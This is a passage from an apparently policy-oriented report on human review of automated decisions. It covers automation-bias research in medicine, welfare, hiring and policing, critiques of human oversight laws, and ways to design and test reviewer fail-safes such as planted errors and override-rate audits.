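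In the ICO's example of meaningful involvement, a recruiter goes through all the scores and profiles, reads the candidates' answers, can consult their CVs, and then decides about each person. At five minutes a file, checking 480 rejections this way would take 40 hours. Some employers will think that too expensive, but they could write a narrower advertisement to attract fewer applicants.

Even a careful recruiter may miss discrimination that is visible only across many files. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a system whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the most successful group's. If three of ten women and four of ten men get interviews, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the promise. With so few people, one more invitation to a woman would remove the difference, so the figures alone are weak evidence of discrimination. The recruiter also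 has to apply discrimination law, whatever threshold the provider chose.

**With only human review**, the outcome depends on whether the woman complains. She may not know that software rejected her, or that her career gap was the reason. If she complains and wins, the employer may already have filled the job and may be able to offer only an apology, compensation or an interview for the next vacancy. The 32 people who never complain get none of these remedies.

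A simple rule would change that by requiring the employer to reopen other people's cases when a complaint reveals a fault that affected them too. If 40 people each have a 15% chance of making a successful complaint, and the complaints are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99%. One success could help all 40 if the reviewer works out why the software rejected the woman and doesn't just reverse her result. Australia had no such rule when people won their individual appeals against Robodebt.

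**With both safeguards**, the recruiter protects 20 people beforehand, and four of the other 20 complain, three of them successfully. The real figure could be better, because an applicant can explain a gap that the recruiter could not interpret. It could also be worse, because applicants may complain less if they know a person has already read their file, and the second reviewer may not want to contradict a colleague.

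The second reviewer may also think too much like the software. Baum and Laux describe a hospital doctor who has used an early-warning system for so long that it has reshaped her idea of which patients are in danger, and she relies on that idea even when she overrides the system. A recruiter who has read thousands of ranked applications could similarly come to see a career gap as a bad sign. The employer would therefore do better to give complaints to someone who has not worked with the rankings, and to hide the score from that person at first.

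Article 22 does not guarantee the woman both safeguards, but her employer can choose to provide both, or another law can require her employer to, as the Platform Work Directive does for workers who lose their accounts.

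## Whether reviewers catch wrongful outputs

The recruiter who caught half of the wrongful rejections was hypothetical. Real reviewers have caught both larger and smaller shares of wrongful outputs, and even a good reviewer lets many mistakes through when the system makes a lot of them.

### A thousand flags

A benefits system flags 1,000 claimants, and 400 of the flags are wrong. One reviewer overturns 70% of the wrong flags and 5% of the right ones. Another overturns 20% and 2%, respectively. The table compares these two reviewers with no reviewer and with one who overturns flags at random.

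| The reviewer overturns | Wrong flags left standing | Right flags left standing | Share of standing flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| 70% of wrong flags and 5% of right ones | 120 | 570 | 17% |
| 20% of wrong flags and 2% of right ones | 320 | 588 | 35% |
| 31% of both, at random | 276 | 414 | 40% |

The random reviewer overturns 310 flags, the same number as the best reviewer, so the number of overturned flags is a poor measure of how well review protects people. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a comparison of six American welfare systems, uses how often reviewers reject recommendations to judge whether human oversight is nominal. A rate near zero is a bad sign when many outputs are wrong, but reviewers can also reach a high rate by rejecting correct outputs.

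To measure how many wrong flags a reviewer catches, someone has to find out afterwards which flags were wrong, so it is easier to assume a rate. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI checks on US food benefits, assumes that reviewers have an 80% chance of correcting each real error they see, regardless of what happens to the others.

The independence assumption matters because people and software often make the same mistakes. If 200 of the 400 wrong flags come from a fault that is also in the reviewer's file or method, as it was in Michigan, she cannot catch them. She catches 70% of the other 200, which leaves 260 wrong flags instead of 120. A second reviewer who works the same way would only reduce that to 218.

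If a reviewer sees only the cases that the system flags, people it didn't flag get no check. Giving the reviewer the unflagged files may not be enough either. The food-benefit simulation assumes that AI cannot detect income from a job the applicant never disclosed, because the case documents would be unlikely to mention it. A person who read only those documents would miss it too.

### Why reviewers go along with the system

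Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. People make errors of commission when they act on a system's wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the system raised no alarm.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people may follow wrong advice because they overlook signs of an error or because they think the system's judgement is better than theirs. People also like mental shortcuts, and accepting a suggestion is the quickest way to finish a task. In a randomised experiment described in the report, 2,784 people worked with suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

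Disagreeing with an automated recommendation may take a reviewer much longer than accepting it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a tool that recommends whether people qualify for benefits and leaves the final decision to a caseworker. One participant in the study pointed out that caseworkers may be short of time and may have to justify any disagreement in a report that quality assurance staff then check. The participant was worried that the safeguard could fail in this way, but the study did not measure how often it does.

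The researcher Lisanne Bainbridge described a more basic problem in a 1983 paper that the EDPS quotes at length. An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks that operator to check the machine. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The operator has a better chance when they know something the machine does not, such as what a claimant said on the telephone.

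Reviewers also see one case at a time, which hides patterns. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, gives the example of a program that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers later tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. The clinicians who had been handling those alerts could not have noticed this from individual cases.

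The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but both groups were more likely to disregard correct advice than to follow incorrect advice. The same reviewer can reject good advice and accept bad advice. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. A reviewer who was less likely to overturn the least accurate of the 1,000 flags could do worse than the one who overturns them at random.

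### Doctors

Sánchez considers a 2023 experiment the clearest measurement of automation bias in medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

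When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for very experienced ones.

The 80% is also informative, because a radiologist who got the rating wrong after a correct suggestion must have rejected good advice. The inexperienced radiologists therefore rejected about a fifth of the good suggestions and corrected about a fifth of the bad ones. A reviewer with those rates would leave 40% of the standing flags wrong in the 1,000-flag example, the same as no reviewer. One who matched the very experienced radiologists would get it down to about 31%. (The comparison is loose, since a flag is either right or wrong and BI-RADS has several categories.)

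These figures are probably too pessimistic for real clinics. The AI was fictitious, it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answer. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how well the radiologists would have done alone.

A February 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers assess the same 20 brain-scan cases with and without AI. In cases where the software wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software but only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Experience protected readers fully here but only partly in the mammography experiment, though the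 exact numbers are not very reliable with only nine readers.

Software can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from the NHS breast-screening programme examined 60 cases. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% when they worked alone but only 39% when they worked with the AI. Even if a reviewer opens the file of someone a system didn't flag, the missing flag may lead them to look less carefully.

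*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an automation bias rate of about 7%. Medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw the software's estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%. In another 29, correct advice led an expert to fix a mistake. The 7% cannot be compared directly with the much higher mammography figures, because it is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right. Time pressure did not make the experts accept wrong advice more often, but their estimates were further off when they accepted it under pressure.

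There is little evidence on how well training helps reviewers catch errors. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases. One group received AI suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and that group reasoned less accurately. Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

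The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from Swedish breast screening. In a trial with 105,934 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual double reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. The gain was much smaller in a trial of general diagnosis, in which fifty doctors worked through written cases. They scored 76% with access to GPT-4, an older AI model, and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own.

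Sánchez suggests that the difference may depend on how hard the advice is to check. A radiologist can look at the spot the software has marked, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. If this is right, officials may catch a wrong face match more easily than a wrong fraud score. An officer can check the match by comparing two photographs, while checking the score may mean repeating the whole investigation.

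*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that combinations of people and AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them helped when the AI was no better than the people, but hurt when it was better. Human review may therefore do less for accuracy as systems improve. But the survey compared people and machines on the same task, whereas a reviewer who asks whether it is fair to demand money from someone like Ms Čakarević is doing a different task from the system's.

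### Recruiters and lenders with biased advice

Most of these experiments test whether people notice inaccurate advice. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested discriminatory advice in a 2023 experiment in Italy and Germany, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Discriminatory advice is closer to a wrongful output because following it can be unlawful even if the advice is accurate.

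In the first stage, 528 people played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much borrowed money to return. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" kind took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans. The "fair" kind ignored both. Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. 460 of them had no AI, 474 had the fair one and 477 had the generic one. The researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

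The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. When deciding without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.

Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. People can ignore much of a system's advice and still be led to discriminate by the rest, which is another reason not to judge reviewers by how often they disagree with the system.

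The incentives may explain part of the result. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose did well, and most would have earned more by following either AI completely. They earned nothing extra for fairness, and their job was to choose applicants, not to stop discriminatory advice. A company that rewards its recruiters only for results would create much the same situation. In follow-up interviews, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

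EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion, but it does not show that recruiters would fail to prevent discrimination if their employer told them what to look for and made them responsible for stopping it.

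### Police officers and judges

Officials making real decisions sometimes trust algorithms too much and sometimes override them harmfully. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which police judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Green also reports that judges in the United States often depart from risk scores, typically in harmful ways. They override recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

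The police trusted the software too much and the judges trusted it too little, and both errors harmed the people affected by their decisions. Neither finding shows what share of wrongful outputs reviewers catch. It is hard to know how many of the judges' overrides were mistakes, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The London study is also several years old, and face-matching software has changed since.

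### Screeners who overrode a broken score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20 using government records. If the score for the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home reaches 18, the tool marks the investigation as "mandatory", and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to skip it.

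A fault in the tool made some database queries return zeros instead of real values, so the screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the screeners' decisions with both the score they saw and the score they should have seen, in real cases up to the end of 2017. It would have been unethical to create these errors deliberately in an experiment with real children.

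The screeners were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The results supported their decisions, as social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families in this range whose scores had been too low and to 15% of the rest.

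Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They chose not to investigate 43% of the reports that the fault had wrongly marked as mandatory, even though this required a supervisor's approval, but they also chose not to investigate 34% of all reports marked as mandatory. Applied to the 1,000 flags, those rates would reduce the share of wrong ones only from 40% to about 36%. This is a harsh reading, because the score is one consideration among several and a screener may have good reasons not to investigate a family with a correct high score. Still, a fail-safe meant to spare families needless investigations depends on screeners spotting scores that are too high.

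By contrast, judges in a Maryland study mentioned by De-Arteaga and colleagues tended to discount recommended sentences that human errors had made too high. They were more likely to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low for violent offences. Which errors people catch seems to depend on the job, and perhaps on which mistake they fear more.

After talking to county staff, De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested several reasons why the screeners did well:

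- They knew what the caller had said, and the tool did not.
- They could look up the family's records, where the correct information was still available, and had time to do so.
- They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.

The tool showed only a score, with no explanation, which may also have helped. An explanation might have exposed the zeros, or it might have persuaded screeners not to look at the records. The study could not test any of these reasons separately.

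Screeners also handled every call, whatever its score, so they could catch cases that the tool had scored too low. A reviewer who sees only flagged cases cannot do this. Checking the records helped because they were correct and only the score was wrong. If the records had been wrong, checking them would have reinforced the mistake.

Later research on the same tool is encouraging. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a study which found that the tool's recommendations were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found that the tool had little effect on racial disparities.

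New staff may not do as well, because they will never have worked without a score. Even experienced staff may lose some skill. Sánchez describes a study of 19 endoscopists in Poland who began using AI to find growths in the bowel. When they worked without AI, they found a growth called an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the change and 22.4% in the three months after. The study only compared these two periods, so something else may have caused the fall.

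### Twelve flawed assumptions

Allegheny's screeners had information, time, experience and the power to disagree. The EDPS warns that organisations often assume that reviewers have these advantages. Its 2025 paper lists twelve assumptions about human oversight that the EDPS considers flawed, and gives a case where each one failed.

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected | In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal |
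| It will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon's symptom checker gave patients wrong advice about serious conditions |
| Automation does not influence a person's judgement | The 27 radiologists followed wrong suggestions |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a reoffending score that was meant only to support them |
| The reviewer has the authority to decide | An advisory group had no power to change the formula for England's 2020 exam grades |
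| People and machines work better together | Pilots of the Boeing 737 Max struggled to override its flight-control system |
| The reviewer has a workable way to override | Some managers in Polish job centres discouraged or banned overrides |
| Explanations improve oversight | In an experiment with 220 clinicians, simple explanations of wrong advice went with worse choices of treatment |
| Oversight can make up for a defective system | Many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge unsafe cancer treatments suggested by IBM's Watson |
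| The reviewer knows what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret a domestic violence score |
| The reviewer is able to do it | The employee in Uber's test car was watching a television show on her phone |
| The reviewer intends to protect people | Robodebt staff processed debt notices without proper review because managers set targets for volume |

The EDPS chose these cases to illustrate its points, so they show that each assumption can fail but not how often. Several also fit more than one row. For example, the Polish advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear rules on overriding, and fixing only one of these problems might have changed little.

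### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green concludes, more radically, that governments should stop relying on human oversight to protect people from algorithms. Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment a system produces a particular output, a definition that covers both gates and switches.

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world and found three approaches to human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that a person must have discretion to depart from the system's output. Seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

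Green argues that each approach fails for a different reason. An agency can get around the first by adding a person who signs everything. The second assumes that people know when to override the system, but most studies find that they override badly. The third usually means that reviewers should be able to disagree, understand the system and consider all the relevant information. But being able to disagree does not help people who disagree in the wrong cases, and explanations can make people trust wrong advice more. People who try to consider everything still give extra weight to whatever the system emphasises, often without realising it.

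Green's second criticism is that these policies do harm by making bad systems look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, but allowed judges to consult it in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because there is no reason to use the score if it can't change any sentence, and the court's worries still apply if it can.

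Having a human reviewer also draws blame away from those who chose the system, a problem Elish calls a moral crumple zone. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, though he had also admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. According to Green, the Austrian employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but then defended it from critics as a mere "second opinion" that staff would check.

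Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight, in two stages. In the first, an agency must justify in writing why it should use the algorithm. The proposal would forbid some uses. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, software can do most of the work. In mixed cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

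An agency that wants a person to oversee the system would also have to show by experiment that people can do this, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it. It would then have to keep monitoring those staff. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the agency's report and could refuse permission. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments cannot use without the council's approval.

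Institutional oversight would have caught some of the worst cases in advance. A council that had to approve a system like MiDAS could have asked why an unanswered questionnaire counted as fraud. But elected bodies can approve bad systems too, especially if officials mislead them. Institutional oversight also applies to whole systems, so someone still has to notice when a person's case is unusual.

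### Bad reviewers or bad conditions

One reply to Green is that reviewers fail mostly because organisations give them an impossible job. The EDPS roughly agrees, attributing many failures to inadequate implementation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of research on AI explanations, offers some support. Nine of the studies it reviewed found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine used online workers who were paid per task and had no stake in the answer, or experts on tasks unlike their own. All four that found no bias used experts doing work that suited them. In the few studies that found bias among experts doing familiar work, the evidence for it was much weaker.

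Green accepts that better design could improve oversight but says that how much is an open question. He also cites the Allegheny study as an exception. But he points out that studies have found automation bias even after people were trained and told to verify the outputs. The mammography experiment, published a year after his article, involved radiologists doing something close to their normal work. Good conditions probably help reviewers catch considerably more errors without making them reliable. Green's demand for evidence still applies, because an agency that believes it has created good conditions should be able to show that its reviewers catch errors.

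Better reviewers would not resolve his complaint about legitimacy either. Even if reviewers removed every false match, a city could still object to police scanning every passerby's face, though greater accuracy would make the system harder to argue against.

The other reply is that review has value even when it catches few errors, for example because it gives people a hearing. Corrêa and colleagues call human involvement in AI decisions "a normative and political choice", which societies might keep even if machines could do the overseeing. Green can accept much of this, because his scheme leaves decisions that need a lot of discretion mainly to people. But the reply doesn't support an agency's claim that its reviewer protects people from wrongful outputs. If she hears everyone affected but catches only 20% of the wrong flags, 320 people still lose their benefits by mistake.

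## Designing and testing a human fail-safe

When a reviewer catches only 20% of the wrong flags, her agency has to find out why before it can improve the check. More training will not help if she has no power to change the result, or if the file leaves out what she needs to know.

### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that a person can reduce risk only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

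Causal power is the ability to change the outcome. The advisory group for England's 2020 exam grades lacked it, so even finding every flaw in the grading formula would not have helped any students. According to the EDPS, the formula gave about 40% of students lower results than their teachers had predicted.

Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. The crew of the warship USS *Vincennes* had the power to hold their fire but lacked this knowledge when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens blames a badly designed radar screen, which did not clearly show how the aircraft was moving, so the crew had to work it out in their heads, on scrap paper or with a calculator.

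A person has self-control if she can choose and carry out any of the available actions. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone supervising a fleet of self-driving cars. The job is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander, and a stop button and perfect data don't help a supervisor who has stopped paying attention.

A human overseer has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risk posed by the automated decisions. In theory, Robodebt staff understood the debt notices and could override them, but their managers set volume targets that gave staff a different aim.

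Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for the result if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and that she is also effective if she has fitting intentions as well.

According to Leiden University, Melanie Fink organises the requirements of Article 14 of the AI Act around three markers: the reviewer's authority, comprehension of the system, and working environment. Authority roughly matches causal power, and comprehension is part of epistemic access. The environment affects whether reviewers can concentrate and whose interests they put first. The content moderators who had seconds to judge each post were working in the wrong environment, however much authority and comprehension they had.

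### Systems that need too much correction

Before designing a check, an agency should ask whether the system is good enough to use. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a May 2026 self-assessment tool for EU institutions, the EDPS considers a system badly designed if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm. It says nobody should put such a system into use until its risks are under control.

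The EDPS does not define "frequent", but a benefits system with 400 wrong flags in every 1,000 would surely qualify. The EU's passenger screening apparently would too, since it was wrong about at least five of every six people it picked out. A passenger information unit could reply that its software only chooses which records a person reads, but that defence is weaker for an agency whose software gives caseworkers a finished recommendation to stop someone's payments.

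### Design choices and their costs

A reviewer who sees a high risk score before she reads the file tends to notice the facts that fit it, which psychologists call anchoring. A fail-safe can have her form her own view before she sees the score. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case before they decide seems to reduce anchoring somewhat, although people like such systems less. It also takes longer, since the reviewer has to work through the file from the beginning.

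Hiding the software's score from a reviewer achieves little if she sees only cases the software flagged. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, suggests mixing in random cases that the software did not select. This also uncovers some cases the software should have flagged, but officials then read the records of people nobody suspected, and the agency has to justify that intrusion.

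Alternatively, the software can present evidence without a recommendation. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares ordinary recommendations with "hypothesis-driven" systems, which help people weigh possible answers for themselves. People using hypothesis-driven systems demanded about as much evidence before deciding as they did without AI.

The EDPS recommends in its checklist that more than one person independently oversee decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. The reviewers can work in sequence, with the second checking the first one's decision, or in parallel, with neither knowing what the other decided. Parallel review prevents the first decision from influencing the second reviewer, but both arrangements can double the staff time.

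The agency also needs a rule for when reviewers disagree. Suppose each reviewer overturns 70% of the wrong flags and 5% of the right ones, and their mistakes are independent. If either reviewer can stop a flag, they stop 91% of the wrong ones and about 10% of the right ones. If both have to object, they stop only 49% of the wrong ones, so the agency has doubled its costs to stop fewer wrong flags than one reviewer would alone. A fail-safe should therefore hold the output whenever the reviewers disagree, until someone resolves the disagreement.

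Two overseers may also each rely on the other. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) developed a template for documenting who oversees what. When they tried it on a hiring process with two official overseers, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility, and concluded that the process needed clearer roles.

**Workload limits.** Checking 1,000 flagged files a week takes 50 hours at 3 minutes each, or 250 hours at 15 minutes each. If a reviewer can spend 30 hours a week on files, the agency needs two reviewers for the shorter check and nine for the longer one. Having two reviewers independently spend 15 minutes on each file would take 500 hours a week and require 17 reviewers.

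An agency that hires two reviewers and asks for the 15-minute check will review 240 of its 1,000 flags each week. With a gate, the other 760 wait. After ten weeks the backlog is 7,600 files, which would take the two reviewers more than seven months to clear even if no new flags arrived. Managers can hire more people or have the software flag fewer claimants, but the easiest response is to tell reviewers to work faster.

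The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends a maximum workload for each shift, whereas many employers set a minimum. It also advises against giving reviewers other tasks at the same time, and recommends breaks for those who make high-stakes or distressing decisions. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward reviewers for accepting outputs quickly.

**Written reasons.** The ICO's guidance page *Human review* asks organisations that use AI to log every override and the reasons for it. If an agency requires reasons only for overrides, agreeing with the system becomes easier than overriding it. Sterz and colleagues warn that a reviewer who doubts she could explain her decision may not override a bad output.

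Requiring reviewers to give reasons when they agree as well removes that difference. At two minutes per file, this would take about 33 hours a week for 1,000 flags. Reviewers may also start pasting the same sentence every time. The agency could make that harder by asking for specifics, such as which document supports the flag and how stopping the payments would affect the claimant.

**Authority to halt the system.** The EDPS wants operators to have "stop-the-line" authority, a term from factory assembly lines, so that they can pause the whole system when they suspect a systemic problem. Without it, a reviewer who notices that dozens of flags share a fault can only correct them one at a time while the software produces more.

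Halting the system by mistake delays everyone, including people waiting for a first payment. The ICO suggests preparing a fallback, such as manual processing, and agreeing how long to use it while developers fix the fault.

**Protection from reprisal.** Staff at Poland's job centres feared punishment partly because of their training. One adviser recalled that a trainer who had helped design the profiling tool told staff not to correct its results "because the Ministry will check it".

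Measuring throughput can punish reviewers for overriding automated decisions, even without an explicit penalty. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes overturning a flag looks one-fifth as productive as a colleague who approves one in three minutes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore describes a reviewer's authority as including the ability to override without harming her career when her employer measures throughput.

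Protecting reviewers from punishment can also shelter careless or hostile ones. The ICO asks organisations to have a way to re-examine decisions if they discover a "rogue" reviewer. An agency could reasonably promise never to punish an honest override that turns out to be wrong, while still disciplining reviewers who approve files without opening them.

### Override rates

The simplest way to monitor reviewers is to count how often they reject the software's output, but a low rejection rate can mean either that the software is accurate or that reviewers miss its errors. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers could have corrected every error if 5% of the recommendations were wrong, but at most a sixth of the errors if 30% were wrong.

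A high override rate also proves little, so *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends that organisations review individual cases as well. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treats the rate as a starting point for further investigation. A sudden change deserves attention, such as a fall in overrides from 20% to 2% in the month after managers introduce a target.

Rereading a sample of real cases gives a better estimate of the share of wrong flags that reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers overturn 250 of 1,000 flags and approve 750, and a separate team then rereads 100 files from each group. The team finds that 90 of the 100 overturned flags were wrong, as were 12 of the 100 approved ones. Applying these rates to all 1,000 flags gives about 225 wrong flags caught and about 90 missed, a detection rate of 71%.

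By the time the second team finds a missed error, the claimant may already have lost money, so the agency should reopen those cases and look for similar ones. The second team may also miss the same errors as the reviewers. If both groups use the same faulty method, the estimate will be too high.

### Planted errors

An agency can measure detection more directly by giving reviewers outputs that it knows are wrongful. In X-ray security screening, software called Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of fictional weapons at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the screener whether she caught or missed each one. The ICO and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens both suggest a similar test, which they call "mystery shopping", for decisions about people.

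If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, their measured detection rate is 70%. With so few errors, luck strongly affects the result, and the Wilson 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 81%. With 200 planted errors and the same detection rate, it would run from 63% to 76%. Results for individual reviewers are much less certain. If ten people share the 50 errors equally, a reviewer who catches all five assigned to her could still have a true detection rate of only 57%.

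The total can also hide the most important failure. Suppose 25 of the planted outputs contain factual mistakes, such as a misplaced comma, and the other 25 are accurate but disproportionate, like the demand for repayment from Ms Čakarević. Reviewers who catch 24 of the factual mistakes and 11 of the disproportionate demands also score 35 out of 50, but they miss more than half of the cases in which the output is factually accurate and acting on it would be unlawful.

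The EDPS accepts planted errors only if they neither affect individuals nor make reviewers perform worse. An agency could meet the first requirement as follows:

1. Invent the claimants, or rebuild closed cases with different names and details, so that nobody's benefit depends on the answer.
2. Write down in advance why each output is wrongful, and have two lawyers confirm it independently.
3. Mark the files in a way that the payment system can read but reviewers cannot see, so that an approval triggers no letter, debt or suspension.
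4. Tell reviewers how they did, then remove the planted files from the agency's statistics and from the data it uses to retrain the software.

Putting a false output on a real person's file is riskier. If the marking fails and the reviewer misses the error, that person loses her benefit because of a test.

Planting five errors a week would produce 50 in ten weeks. At 15 minutes per file, reviewing them would take only 75 minutes a week, though preparing convincing cases would take longer. Planting many more could lead reviewers to think the software makes more mistakes than it does. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the software openly. An agency can reduce that risk by announcing that tests will happen and using the results to fix workloads and screens before considering whether individual reviewers are at fault.

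### Counting needless stops

A reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting everything, so a test must also count the correct outputs she rejects. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, uses signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their tendency to raise an alarm.

Let *H* be the share of wrongful outputs that the reviewer stops and *F* the share of sound outputs that she stops. Her sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. If she cannot tell wrongful outputs from sound ones, *d′* is zero. The table applies this formula to 1,000 flags, 400 of them wrong.

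| Reviewer | *H* | *F* | *d′* | Wrong flags left standing | Right flags stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to stop a flag | 70% | 5% | 2.2 | 120 | 30 |
| Quick to stop a flag | 90% | 19% | 2.2 | 40 | 114 |
| Choosing at random | 31% | 31% | 0 | 276 | 186 |

The reluctant reviewer and the quick one tell right flags from wrong ones equally well, but the quick one needs less evidence to stop a flag. An agency that wants the reluctant reviewer to catch more wrong flags can tell her to hold a file whenever she has doubts. That would not help a reviewer with a low *d′*, who has trouble telling right flags from wrong ones and needs better information, more time or more training.

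How readily a reviewer should stop an output depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Under the same paper's formula, if letting a wrongful output through does ten times as much harm as stopping a sound one, she should stop any output with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being wrongful. When stopping a flag means only a few more days of payments to someone who may not qualify, a reviewer who often stops correct flags may be doing what the agency needs.

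### Testing the safe state

The agency can plant errors to measure how well reviewers check outputs, but this doesn't show what happens when nobody checks. To test that, the agency can send through outputs about invented claimants and tell staff not to review them. If, after a week, the system has ordered any of those claimants' payments to stop, the arrangement is not a fail-safe, however good the reviewers are.

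An arrangement is fail-safe only for particular failures, so the agency should test several, such as a crashed review screen, an expired password, or a reviewer who resigns with 300 files open. The agency should also check that pending decisions do not take effect automatically after a forgotten time limit.

### Checklists, experiments and pass marks

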